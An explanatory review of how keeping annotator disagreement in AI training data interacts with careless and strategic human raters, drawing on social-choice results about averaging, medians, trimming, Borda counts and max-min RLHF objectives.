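# Strategic Misreporting and Low-Quality Raters When Annotator Disagreement Is Preserved

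## What it means to keep raters' disagreement, and what changes when it is kept

Developers of AI systems pay raters to judge what those systems write. Raters mark a chatbot's reply as harmful or harmless, score it, or pick the better of two replies, and developers use these judgments to train and test models. Several raters usually judge each item, and they often disagree on questions of value. The standard practice has been to keep the most common answer and discard the rest. In a growing body of research, researchers keep the spread of answers in the dataset, the model or the goal of training. This protects minority opinion, but it also gives each label more influence, including labels given carelessly or to sway the result.

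Suppose ten raters judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and eight say no and two say yes. A yes is dissent if the rater read the reply, thought about it and found it harmful, perhaps knowing something about the people it describes that the other eight do not. It is a low-effort label if she clicked without reading. A rater who usually works this way is a spammer. Random spammers pick answers by chance, while fixed spammers repeat one answer. The yes is strategic misreporting if she thinks this reply is harmless but says yes to push models in general to be stricter.

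All three leave the same entry in the dataset, a single yes. Telling them apart requires more data, such as the rater's other answers, the time she spent, or a second rating of the same item some weeks later. Motives can also be hard to classify. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works on rater disagreement, mention labels that raters choose strategically to maximise their pay. These labels belong with the low-effort ones because the rater wants money for little work, whereas a strategic misreporter cares what the model ends up doing.

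### Why majority labelling could live with bad raters

Majority labelling turns the eight and two into a single "not harmful". It assumes that each item has one correct answer and that raters are imprecise instruments for finding it. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that worry about spam and inattention was a major motive for the practice. It works rather well against both. Suppose two of the ten raters are spammers who label by coin flip, and the other eight all agree. The majority label is right every time. But in three cases out of four, at least one spammer will differ from the eight, and the recorded split will make the item look contested although no attentive rater contests it.

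An honest dissenter is just as powerless to change the label. In the example, if one rater switches from no to yes, the vote becomes seven to three for no, and the label is still no. Four raters would have to switch for yes to win.

### RLHF and the Bradley–Terry model

Much of the argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's comparisons of its replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores each reply. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. RLHF is now one of several training methods, but it is still the main one for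 learning from human preferences.

In a pairwise comparison a rater sees two replies to the same prompt, A and B, and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the picks to the scores. If the replies have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted probability that a rater picks A depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1.39 in A's favor gives 80%. Training finds the scores that make the observed picks most probable. So if eight of ten raters pick A, and developers train on all ten picks, the best-fitting gap is ln(8/2), or 1.39. If one of those eight switches sides, the gap falls to ln(7/3), or 0.85. But if developers first reduce the ten picks to the majority's choice, they train the model as if the raters were unanimous, and that rater's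 switch has no effect.

That arithmetic holds for one pair in isolation, but a real reward model learns from thousands of pairs at once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that standard reward models, even when trained on every label, favour one reply about as firmly when raters disagree as when they agree. Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single number, and it was better at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on.

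The formula also assumes that one set of scores fits everybody. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that when groups of raters have different preferences, the fitted model reproduces the average of those preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. If four fifths of the raters prefer A with probability 0.9 and the remaining fifth with probability 0.1, the pooled model learns 0.74, which describes neither group, and the language model learns to write replies like A. They also prove a lower limit on the mismatch between the pooled reward and a group's own reward, and this limit rises as the group's share falls.

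Pooling is therefore already an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many raters' labels into one score, model or policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point and adds that pooling can give raters a reason to misreport.

### Four ways of keeping the disagreement

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train on the distribution of labels. For the example item, the model learns "harmful, with probability 0.2" instead of "not harmful". With ten raters, one label moves that target by 0.1, but few datasets have ten raters per item. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had 3.1 on average, and Zhang and colleagues worked with three to five, so a single label there makes up between a fifth and a third of the target. When numerical ratings are averaged, a rater can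 move the average further by choosing a more extreme number, which creates an incentive to exaggerate.

Developers can also model each rater separately. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) gave a text classifier one shared body and a separate output for every rater. Given a new reply, such a model might predict that raters 3 and 7 would call it harmful and the other eight would not. They tested it on 27,665 social-media posts that a pool of 18 raters had checked for hate speech. When its predicted votes were combined by majority, the model matched the real majority label better than one trained directly on majority labels, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 59.5 and 57.3. On a dataset of emotions the results were mixed.

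A rater has only one of the 18 predicted votes on any post, but the model predicts her vote on every post, including the thousands she never saw. Careless or slanted labelling can therefore affect far more posts than the ones she labelled. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also suggest sending posts to human moderators when the predicted votes split, so a few habitual dissenters or spammers could fill the moderators' queue.

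Another option is to keep one label per group. If the two yes votes come from the only two raters under 25, the item becomes "harmful" for younger raters and "not harmful" for the rest. NUTMEG, a statistical model by Ivey and colleagues that Xu and Jurgens discuss, infers a label for each demographic group and estimates how competent the raters are. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead forms the groups from raters' agreement with one another. The effect of a single rater's label then depends on the size of the group. In a group of three where two raters disagree, the third decides the group's answer. When the groups are formed from the labels, a rater's labels also determine which group she is placed in.

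Finally, developers can leave the labels unchanged and give groups weight in the objective. Chakraborty and colleagues fit a separate reward model for each group that their algorithm infers from the comparisons. They then apply a max-min objective, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. They choose the language model π that maximises the minimum, over groups u, of F(u, π), where F is group u's expected reward less the penalty for drift. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes this approach as the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences.

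Suppose the eight raters form one group and the two form another. Group size no longer matters, and training prioritizes the group of two as long as it is worse off. Each of its members then supplies half the evidence about the group that guides the whole model's training, whereas under majority labelling that person's label changed nothing.

### Is the disagreement information or error?

One reason to keep disagreement is that majority labels leave some raters' views out. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how closely each rater agreed with the majority label in eight tasks. Agreement was very poor (a kappa below 0.3, on a scale that corrects for chance) for 27 of 82 raters in a disgust-detection task and about a third of 1,481 raters in a sentiment task. White raters agreed with the majority somewhat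 more than Black raters did, 0.42 against 0.37 on average, though the spread within each group was far larger than the gap between them. Careless labeling also lowers agreement, as Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge, so it remains unclear how much of the disagreement discarded by majority labels reflects opinion.

Fleisig and colleagues note that a rater far from the mean is biased in the statistical sense, but the mean, rather than her rating, may be wrong if she belongs to the community the item is about and the other raters do not.

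In Zhang and colleagues' two datasets of paired replies, raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% and 24% of pairs. Their manual analysis linked most of these disagreements to factors such as length, format or an ambiguous request, and they concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than rater error. However, the researchers assigned these causes themselves, and a careless vote for the shorter reply would look much like a preference for brevity.

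Some evidence suggests that keeping disagreement also has practical benefits. Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies, and found disagreement on 85% of items, counting any difference on a five-point scale. They then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in five different ways. Keeping every rating cut the models' toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.158 for majority labels and 0.039 for keeping only the items on which all raters agreed. Their headline figure is that keeping every rating achieved a 53% larger reduction than majority voting. But plain averaging did about as well, with a reduction of 0.229, so most of the benefit seems to come from counting minority labels at all, and little from preserving them as separate labels. Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that dissenters would accept the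 model.

One objection to keeping disagreement is that some of it is error. Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that the amount of error depends on the task. If raters disagree about how often a name occurs in a document, someone has miscounted. Raters judging whether a remark is sexist draw on their own beliefs, so some disagreement is expected. But fatigue and unclear instructions cause errors in subjective tasks too, and Kraus and Kroll reject the view that all labels in such tasks are equally good.

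The disagreement in one dataset has been read both as systematic and as error. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100, and concluded that the disagreement was systematic. For instance, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But the traits they measured explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% once they let the traits interact. Li and colleagues answer that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits what any trait could explain. That is fair, but much of the disagreement could still be error.

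Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched the same ratings for people who contradicted themselves. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to much the same request in different words. In another dataset, PRISM, a rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such contradictions over identical material and attributed 57% to raters who had no real preference to report. Contradictions persisted among people who had passed attention checks, so low effort is only part of the explanation. Some raters presumably read carefully, have no view, and answer because the form requires it.

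These errors lean in one direction. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. Majority labelling can therefore correct for scattered mistakes but not for mistakes that lean the same way. Filtering out inconsistent raters can also distort the results, because it makes the recorded opinion stricter and nobody has shown that the lenient ratings were all mistakes. On this evidence, raters do disagree on questions of value, but a spread of labels needs some further check before it can be treated as a spread of opinion.

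### Present practice

Research has moved towards keeping disagreement faster than deployed systems have. Xu and Jurgens trace a shift from predicting one consensus label to predicting individual raters' labels, then those of groups, and recently whole distributions of labels, though few papers do this yet. They warn that observed disagreement may reflect confusion and fatigue as well as differences of perspective.

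In RLHF, reward models still learn to predict the majority label, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, and developers filter out or downweight the items that divide raters most. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that methods designed for plural values are not yet used in broadly available models. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even these methods can collapse several acceptable answers into one.

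What a dataset's makers release determines how much anyone else can check. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish datasets that release only the final label, the split among raters, each anonymous rater's labels, or those labels along with the raters' backgrounds. A developer who has only the split can train on the distribution, but cannot test whether the two raters who said yes were paying attention, because their other answers are not available.

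Published papers often leave out raters' language proficiency and training. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 labelling tasks in language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. For 90% of the tasks, the papers reported how raters were recruited, but they reported language proficiency for only 24% and gave information about training for only 19%.

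## Why raters exaggerate when ratings are averaged

When developers average numerical ratings, a rater who disagrees with the others can pull the result towards her own view by exaggerating. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three raters score a chatbot's reply from 0 to 10. Two think it deserves a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If all three are honest, the average is 5. If the third rater reports 0 instead, the average drops to 4, which is closer to the 3 she believes is right.

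### The best report for one rater

Suppose n raters score a reply, and one of them wants the average to come out at t. The other raters' scores add up to S. If she reports x, the average is (x + S)/n, so she gets exactly what she wants by reporting

x = nt − S

If this number falls outside the scale, her best report is the nearest endpoint. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) gives a more general version of the rule that allows some raters to count for more than others. For the dissenter above, the formula gives 3 × 3 − 12, or −3, so she reports 0. The average is then 4, still above the 3 she wanted. If she had wanted a 5, she would have reported 15 − 12, or 3, and the average would have been 5.

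In a group of n raters, a rater has to move her report by n points to move the average by one point. She therefore needs to exaggerate more when she has less influence. In a group of ten, she has to exaggerate by five points to shift the average by half a point.

### When every rater exaggerates

The other two raters in the example wanted a 6 and now face an average of 4. Suppose they respond one at a time. For the first, the formula gives 18 − 0 − 6, or 12, so he reports 10 and the average rises to 5.3. The other then needs 18 − 0 − 10, or 8, which brings the average to 6. The dissenter would like to pull it down again, but she is already at 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, because no rater can do better by changing only their own report. The dissenter ends up with a 6, although she would have had a 5 if everyone had been honest.

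Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* that if all the raters want different results, at most one of them reports anything other than an end of the scale. If there is such a rater, the average is exactly what she wants. This holds in pure equilibria, in which nobody picks a report at random, and it applies to any weighted sum of reports plus a constant, of which the plain average is the simplest case.

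A rater whose report lies between the ends of the scale can still move the average up or down, so she will keep that report only if the average already equals her target. The average cannot equal two different targets at once, so two raters can both settle between the ends only if they share a target, which is why one of the two above could stop at 8.

Suppose four of five raters want a 7 and one wants a 2. Their honest reports average 6. If only the dissenter exaggerates, she reports 0 and brings the average down to 5.6. But the other four can respond by raising their reports to 8.75 each, which makes the average 7, exactly what they want. The dissenter is then five points from the result she wants, compared with four if everyone is honest. General exaggeration can therefore shift influence from a minority to a majority, which then has no reason to want it stopped.

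Suppose three raters want a 7 and two want a 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 5. In equilibrium, the three report 10 and the two report 0, so the average is 6. The two minority raters keep the average below 7, but it is further from the 2 they want than if everyone had been honest.

Renault and Trannoy give a shortcut for finding these results. The equilibrium average is the median of the n raters' true targets and n − 1 evenly spaced fixed numbers. For five raters on a scale from 0 to 10, the fixed numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, which are the averages when one, two, three or four raters report 10 and the rest report 0. With four raters against one, the full list is 2, 2, 4, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, and its median is 7. With three against two, the median is 6.

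A lone dissenter can gain slightly when everyone exaggerates. Suppose four raters find a reply almost harmless and want a 1, while a fifth sees moderate harm and wants a 5. The honest average is 1.8, and the equilibrium average is 2. The average rises because the four can lower their reports by only one point each, while the dissenter can raise hers by five. As Renault and Trannoy explain, raters near the middle of the scale have the most room to exaggerate.

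Exaggeration also hides how far apart the raters are. Suppose the two dissenters in the case of three against two want a 5 instead of a 2. The honest average rises from 5 to 6.2, but the equilibrium reports are still 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10, with an average of 6. A developer who kept the individual ratings to study disagreement would see the same extreme split in both cases, even though the two groups differ by only two points in the second.

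Raters seldom know one another's opinions. Conitzer and colleagues note that people might have less incentive to manipulate if they don't know others' preferences or the aggregation rule, but warn that designers often cannot guarantee this ignorance, just as they often cannot keep a computer system secure by hiding how it works.

Ignorance of others' preferences may not reduce exaggeration much anyway. Li and colleagues also analyse raters who know only their own targets. Suppose five raters know that their scores will be averaged, and each expects the others' targets to be spread evenly over a 0-to-10 scale. In equilibrium, everyone who wants less than a 4 reports 0 and everyone who wants more than a 6 reports 10. In between, a rater who wants t reports 5t − 20, so someone who wants a 5.5 reports a 7.5. If the targets really are spread evenly, four fifths of raters report 0 or 10.

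### The median and Moulin's theorem

If the developer takes the median of the ratings instead, the dissenter in the first example gains nothing by exaggerating. The median of 3, 6 and 6 is 6, and so is the median of 0, 6 and 6. The same is true for any odd number of raters. If the median is higher than a rater would like, her honest report is below it. Any other report below the median leaves it unchanged, and a report above it can only push it up, further from what she wants. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the median is too low for her. The median is therefore strategyproof, which means that no rater can gain by misreporting.

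This argument assumes that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each rater has one favourite result and, on either side of it, likes results less the further away they are. The assumption matters because theorems from the 1970s, cited by Conitzer and colleagues, show that in general every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards manipulation.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified the rules that avoid this problem when preferences are single-peaked. Renault and Trannoy state his theorem for rules that use only raters' favourite values, treat all raters alike and never choose a result that could be changed to everyone's benefit. Such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it takes the median of the n favourite values and n − 1 numbers fixed in advance. Economists call these numbers phantom voters. Putting half of them at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median.

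Combining Moulin's theorem with the shortcut for averages shows that if a developer places the phantom voters at 2, 4, 6 and 8, five honest raters will get exactly the result that averaging would have produced after everyone had exaggerated. A developer willing to accept strategic averaging could therefore get the same scores from a strategyproof rule, which gives raters no reason to distort the ratings that go into the dataset.

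The ordinary median has a price, however. It takes no account of how far a minority is from the majority, and in small groups it often takes no account of the minority at all:

| What the five raters want | Average, all honest | Average, all exaggerating | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 7, 7, 7, 2, 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 7, 7, 7, 5, 5 | 6.2 | 6 | 7 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 |

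In the first three rows, the median is 7 whether one or two raters dissent and whether they want a 2 or a 5. For a developer who started averaging to give minorities some weight, using the median is close to going back to majority labels.

Renault and Trannoy trace the difference to two principles of fairness. An average stays the same if one rater moves up by two points and another moves down by two. A median stays the same if one rater is added at the bottom of the scale and another at the top. Both principles sound reasonable, but Renault and Trannoy prove that no rule that respects unanimous opinion can satisfy both.

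One argument for the median, made by Dietrich and List (2026) in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, is that it is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another majority considers not too low. The median also resists extreme answers. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 visitors to a country fair had guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. A few guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have changed that median, and a few careless ratings of 0 or 10 will usually barely move the median of a large group of raters.

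The median is less reliable when raters judge several connected things. In an example by Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total equals the product of their other two estimates. But multiplying the median output per worker (106,000 euros) by the median number of workers (26 million) gives 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion. The same could happen on a rating form where the overall score follows from separate marks for accuracy and tone.

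Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions are linked in this way, no rule that accepts every consistent set of answers can at once prevent manipulation, always give consistent results, and treat both raters and competing answers equally. Developers can use medians in RLHF, but each rating then affects a model's answers to many prompts, so the median's guarantee for a single score may not carry over.

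### Why the average survives

Most institutions that collect numerical scores still average them, including universities that ask students to evaluate teachers and conferences that review papers. Li and colleagues say this is often a conscious choice and cite several published reasons for it. The average of honest reports is the best single summary if large errors matter disproportionately, because it minimises the sum of squared distances from the raters' opinions. Some policymakers believe people with extreme views deserve a voice even if this invites cheating. A median with phantom voters is also hard to explain to the public.

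The first of these reasons assumes that raters report honestly, which averaging discourages. The second is also weaker than it looks, because the table shows that once everyone exaggerates, a minority's distance from the majority can stop affecting the result.

A more practical reason is that averages work for quantities that have to add up to a fixed total. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, imagine three people dividing a budget among three projects. Each wants to split it equally between two projects, and each leaves out a different one. The median proposal for every project is then half the budget, so the medians add up to 150%. Averages always add up to 100% if each person's proposal allocates the whole budget.

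Renault and Trannoy make the best argument for averaging. They show that even when raters are strategic, exaggeration can distort the average by only a limited amount. If the honest average of a large group is m on a scale from 0 to 1, the equilibrium average lies between 1 − √(1 − m) and √m. For an honest average of 5 out of 10, the equilibrium average is between 2.9 and 7.1. The median of such a group could lie anywhere on the scale. For example, if 51% of raters want a 0 and 49% want a 10, the median is 0, but the average is 4.9 whether or not they are strategic, because the ratings they want are already at the ends of the scale.

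Averaging does not always come closer than the median to the honest average, though. Renault and Trannoy describe a group in which 60% of people have targets spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the other 40% want exactly 4. The honest average is 2.8. When people vote strategically, averaging gives 4 and the median gives about 3.3.

### Exaggeration in the laboratory

Several economists have tested whether people exaggerate. In the experiments described here, the researchers assigned each subject a favourite result and paid more the closer the group's result came to it. Most raters have a less clear incentive, because their pay does not depend on how the finished model behaves. The experiments therefore measure whether people notice and use the opportunity to exaggerate, but not how often raters of AI systems want to use it.

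The first experiment on averaging was *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, by Marchese and Montefiori (2011). According to Renault and Trannoy, it found no strong misrepresentation, and the results fell between what honest and fully strategic voters would produce.

Later experiments found more exaggeration. In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018), 168 students voted in groups of 21. Each student was assigned a position between 0 and 20 and voted for a number in that range, and the result was the average vote. In theory, everyone below 10 should have voted 0 and everyone above 10 should have voted 20. Among the students who knew how the group's positions were distributed, 44.4% of votes followed this strategy exactly and only 8.9% were honest. The other votes did neither, so these students were far from perfectly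 strategic, but 35% of them never voted for their own position.

Students voted strategically much more often as they gained experience. In the first five rounds they did not see the results, and only about a quarter of votes were fully strategic. In the next five rounds they saw the average after each vote. Among those who did not know the others' positions, the fully strategic share rose from 30% in the first two of these rounds to 51% in the last two. The share dropped when these students received a new position, which suggests that some had found a good vote by trial and error without understanding why it worked. Raters who never see the final average are in much the same situation as the students in the first five rounds, when fully strategic votes were less common but still made up about a quarter of the total.

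Students near the middle of the scale exaggerated least, with 23% of their votes fully strategic, compared with 58% for those near the ends. Students who had taken a course in game theory exaggerated more often than the others.

Puppe and Rollmann put 120 subjects into groups of five, and each group divided 100 units of money among three projects. In half the groups, the division was the average of the members' proposals. Only 5.7% of proposals in these groups were honest, excluding cases where honesty was itself the strategic choice. When subjects did not know what the others wanted, the honest share fell from 21% in the first round to 2.3% in the fifth.

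The two experiments had different results on whether knowing what others want affects how people vote. De Sinopoli and colleagues found no effect, as 44.4% of votes were fully strategic with this information and 44.0% without it. Puppe and Rollmann found less honesty and more equilibrium play when subjects had the information. One explanation is that people voting on a single scale can guess which way to exaggerate from their own position, while the best direction is harder to see with three projects. But Puppe and Rollmann's subjects always played the rounds without information first, so practice may account for some of the difference between their rounds.

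### Dishonest votes under the median

The median made people more honest, but much less than theory might suggest. De Sinopoli and colleagues repeated their experiment with 84 new students, using the median instead of the average. Only 19.6% of votes were honest, and the share did not grow with experience. Puppe and Rollmann had the other half of their groups use medians rescaled to add up to the budget, and 19.0% of those groups' proposals were honest.

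Much of this dishonesty did not change the result. If a student wants a 5 and the median is 10, the median stays at 10 whether she votes 5, 2 or 0. Puppe and Rollmann found that 59.7% of proposals under the median rule were a best reply to honest proposals from everyone else, even though most proposals were not honest. In each set-up, one member of the group could get her ideal budget if the others were honest. Subjects in that position told the truth 30% of the time, compared with 16% for the rest. A few said afterwards that they had misreported to irritate the others.

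Rescaling also made Puppe and Rollmann's version manipulable in theory. In two of their four set-ups, one member could get her ideal budget, but only by submitting a well-chosen false proposal. None of the subjects in that position found it.

Subjects earned a mean of 39.3 units per round under the rescaled median and 33.3 under the average, so the median worked better for reaching a decision. But a strategyproof rule only removes the reward for lying, and many people still lie when there is no penalty for it. This matters for developers who keep every rating, because they need the individual ratings to be honest as well as the final score.

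### Trimming the extremes

Some organisations compromise by trimming, which means dropping the highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest. Exaggeration can still work under this rule, because a dropped score can change which other scores are kept. Suppose four judges give 4, 5, 6 and 9, and a fifth wants an 8. If she reports 8, the organisers drop the 4 and the 9, and the remaining 5, 6 and 8 average 6.3. If she reports 10, they drop her score instead of the 9, and the average rises to 6.7.

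Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, prove that trimming the highest and lowest scores does not stop strategic raters from exaggerating to the ends of the scale unless only the median is left. They assume that raters can coordinate, because otherwise almost any result could be an equilibrium. Trimming more scores moves the result towards the median rater's preferred score and away from the middle of the scale. If three raters want a 7 and two want a 2, dropping one score from each end leaves 0, 10 and 10, which average 6.7. The result would be 6 with a plain average and 7 with the median.

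They also tested the plain average, the trimmed average and the median on groups of five people. Trimming made extreme subjects slightly more honest, but not enough to offset its effect on the result, which moved towards the median as the theory predicts. The statistician Galton complained that averaging gives cranks influence in proportion to their crankiness. In these experiments, trimming reduced that influence without making most people sincere. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the published version of the study, adds that trimming promotes efficiency.

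Evidence from sport is more favourable to trimming. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, analysed 29,383 judges' scores from freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow. Until the 2018/19 season, the organisers averaged the scores of all five judges. They then enlarged the panel, usually to six, and began dropping the highest and lowest scores.

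Before the change, judges scored skiers from their own country higher than the rest of the panel did, by 0.43 points out of 100 in men's events and 0.58 in women's. Afterwards, they scored them 0.10 points lower in men's events and 0.21 higher in women's. In the full statistical analysis, the favouritism was significant before the change and mostly insignificant after it.

These judges may have had a reason for restraint that raters lack. The official results name every judge and cross out the scores that the organisers dropped, so a biased score can damage a judge's career. An automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores, introduced in the 2019/20 season, may also have contributed to the change, although Krumer and colleagues report that judges' scores for the same run did not become more alike afterwards. Raters of AI systems usually work anonymously, so trimming their scores would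 not put the same pressure on them.

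## How protecting minorities in a trained model rewards misreporting

The median protects a single score from exaggeration, but developers who use RLHF train a whole model, and each label slightly affects its answers to prompts that nobody rated. A rater who wants to influence those answers can do more than exaggerate a score. For example, she can pretend to value a quality she doesn't care about, or rank an unrelated reply dishonestly to help her favourite.

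### Pooled comparisons work like a Borda count

In ordinary RLHF, developers pool all the raters' comparisons and fit one set of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank replies by Borda count, the share of comparisons a reply wins when raters compare it equally often with every other reply. Borda count is also a voting rule, and voting theorists have long known that it can reward misreporting.

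The result follows from how training sets the scores. Training adjusts each reply's score until the share of comparisons that the Bradley–Terry model predicts it will win equals the share it really won. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write this condition as

Borda(y) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over rival replies z

where r is the score and σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the predicted probability that reply y beats reply z. The right-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so the reply with the larger share of wins always has the higher score.

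Suppose five raters compare four replies, A, B, C and D, in every possible pair. Three of them rank the replies in that order. The other two prefer B to A but otherwise agree. Each reply takes part in 15 comparisons. If everyone is honest, A wins 13 and B wins 12, so A gets the highest score. Now suppose one of the two dissenters falsely claims that A is also worse than C and D. A then wins only 11 comparisons, so B gets the highest score with 12. The dissenter reported her preference between A and B honestly, and three of the five raters still prefer A to B.

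Without reply D, the same lie would only have produced a tie. Each extra reply gives her another chance to make A lose.

Majority labelling would have stopped this particular lie from working. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the scores. Replies then rank by how many of these majority contests they win, and A wins all three of its contests with or without the lie.

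Misreporting under a Borda count doesn't always have selfish effects. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The poorer users need this information badly, but a comparison records only which reply a person prefers, not how much it matters to them. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grants out. A poorer student who ranked the main rival to the reply about grants below replies she liked even less would be misreporting, but she would also be expressing a real need that honest comparisons don't record.

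The Borda result applies to an ideal case where developers have unlimited comparisons and each reply can have any score. In a real reward model, the score of one reply affects the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that simple reward models can then rank one reply above another even when every rater prefers the other. This makes the effect of a lie harder for both raters and developers to predict.

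### Exaggeration under a max-min objective

Developers can protect small groups more directly with a max-min objective, but this gives every group a reason to look worse off than it is. Suppose they are choosing how strict a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Group A wants a 2, group B wants a 7, and each group's loss is its distance from the result. The max-min rule makes the larger loss as small as possible, so it equalises the losses at 4.5, where each group is 2.5 points from what it wants. If group A reports its losses at double strength, the rule solves

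2(x − 2) = 7 − x

and the result moves to 3.67. Group A's true loss falls to 1.67 and group B's rises to 3.33. If group A quadruples its reported losses, the result is 3.

Group B can do the same. If both groups double their reported losses, the result returns to 4.5, but the developers no longer know how strongly either group feels. Since the rule ignores group size, two raters can move the result as far as eight hundred can.

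Raters who only pick between replies can also exaggerate in this way, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from its consistency. If a group's members would honestly pick the less strict reply in 80% of comparisons, they can double the fitted gap between the scores by picking it in 94%. A rater can do this by making fewer exceptions than she honestly would, and her labels will look like those of someone with firm convictions.

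### How one rater can take over a model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses strategic raters more generally. In its model, replies have measurable features, which might include detail or warmth. A rater's reward for a reply is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight she gives it. An honest rater labels a fixed set of comparisons according to her true weights, with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic rater, who cares only about what the final model does, picks false weights and labels as if she held them.

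Kleine Buening and colleagues show that MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, is not strategyproof. Suppose a model must always give one of two replies. Reply A has 0.5 units each of detail and warmth, while reply B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. Rater 1 cares only about detail, and rater 2 cares equally about both.

| | Rater 1's true reward | Rater 1's reward if she pretends to dislike warmth | Rater 2's reward |
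|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reply B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

If both raters are honest, the method picks A, because the worse-off rater gets 0.5 from A and 0.375 from B. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A seems to give her nothing. The method then picks B, and her true reward rises to 0.75. Rescaling all raters' reports to the same overall strength would not stop her, because she has also changed what she claims to want.

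The same lie works against Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximises the raters' average reward and uses cautious estimates where data are scarce. Suppose rater 2 now cares only about warmth. If both raters report honestly, reply A has a total reward of 1 and reply B has 0.75. After rater 1's lie, A's reported total falls to 0.5, so the method picks B. Rater 1 gains 0.25, and rater 2 gets no reward.

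Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can destroy almost all the benefit that Pessimistic Social Welfare would have produced. She does this by claiming a strong preference for something nobody cares about. Suppose nine raters care mildly about accuracy, with a weight of 1 each, and reply A has 0.99 units of it. A tenth rater cares only about a quality that is absent from A and barely present in reply B, where it is worth 0.01 to her. B also has a full unit of rhyme, which no rater cares about. If the tenth rater reports a weight of 9 on rhyme, B's reported total is 9 and A's is 8.91. The method picks B, and the true total falls from 8.91 to 0.01.

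This only works if the method lets one rater report a preference as strong as the other nine raters' preferences combined. Developers could limit the damage by capping the weights, but the cap would also limit raters whose strong preferences are real.

### The cost of removing the incentive

A strategyproof method, which completely removes the incentive to misreport, can perform very badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, however much data is collected. With ten raters, that is at most a tenth.

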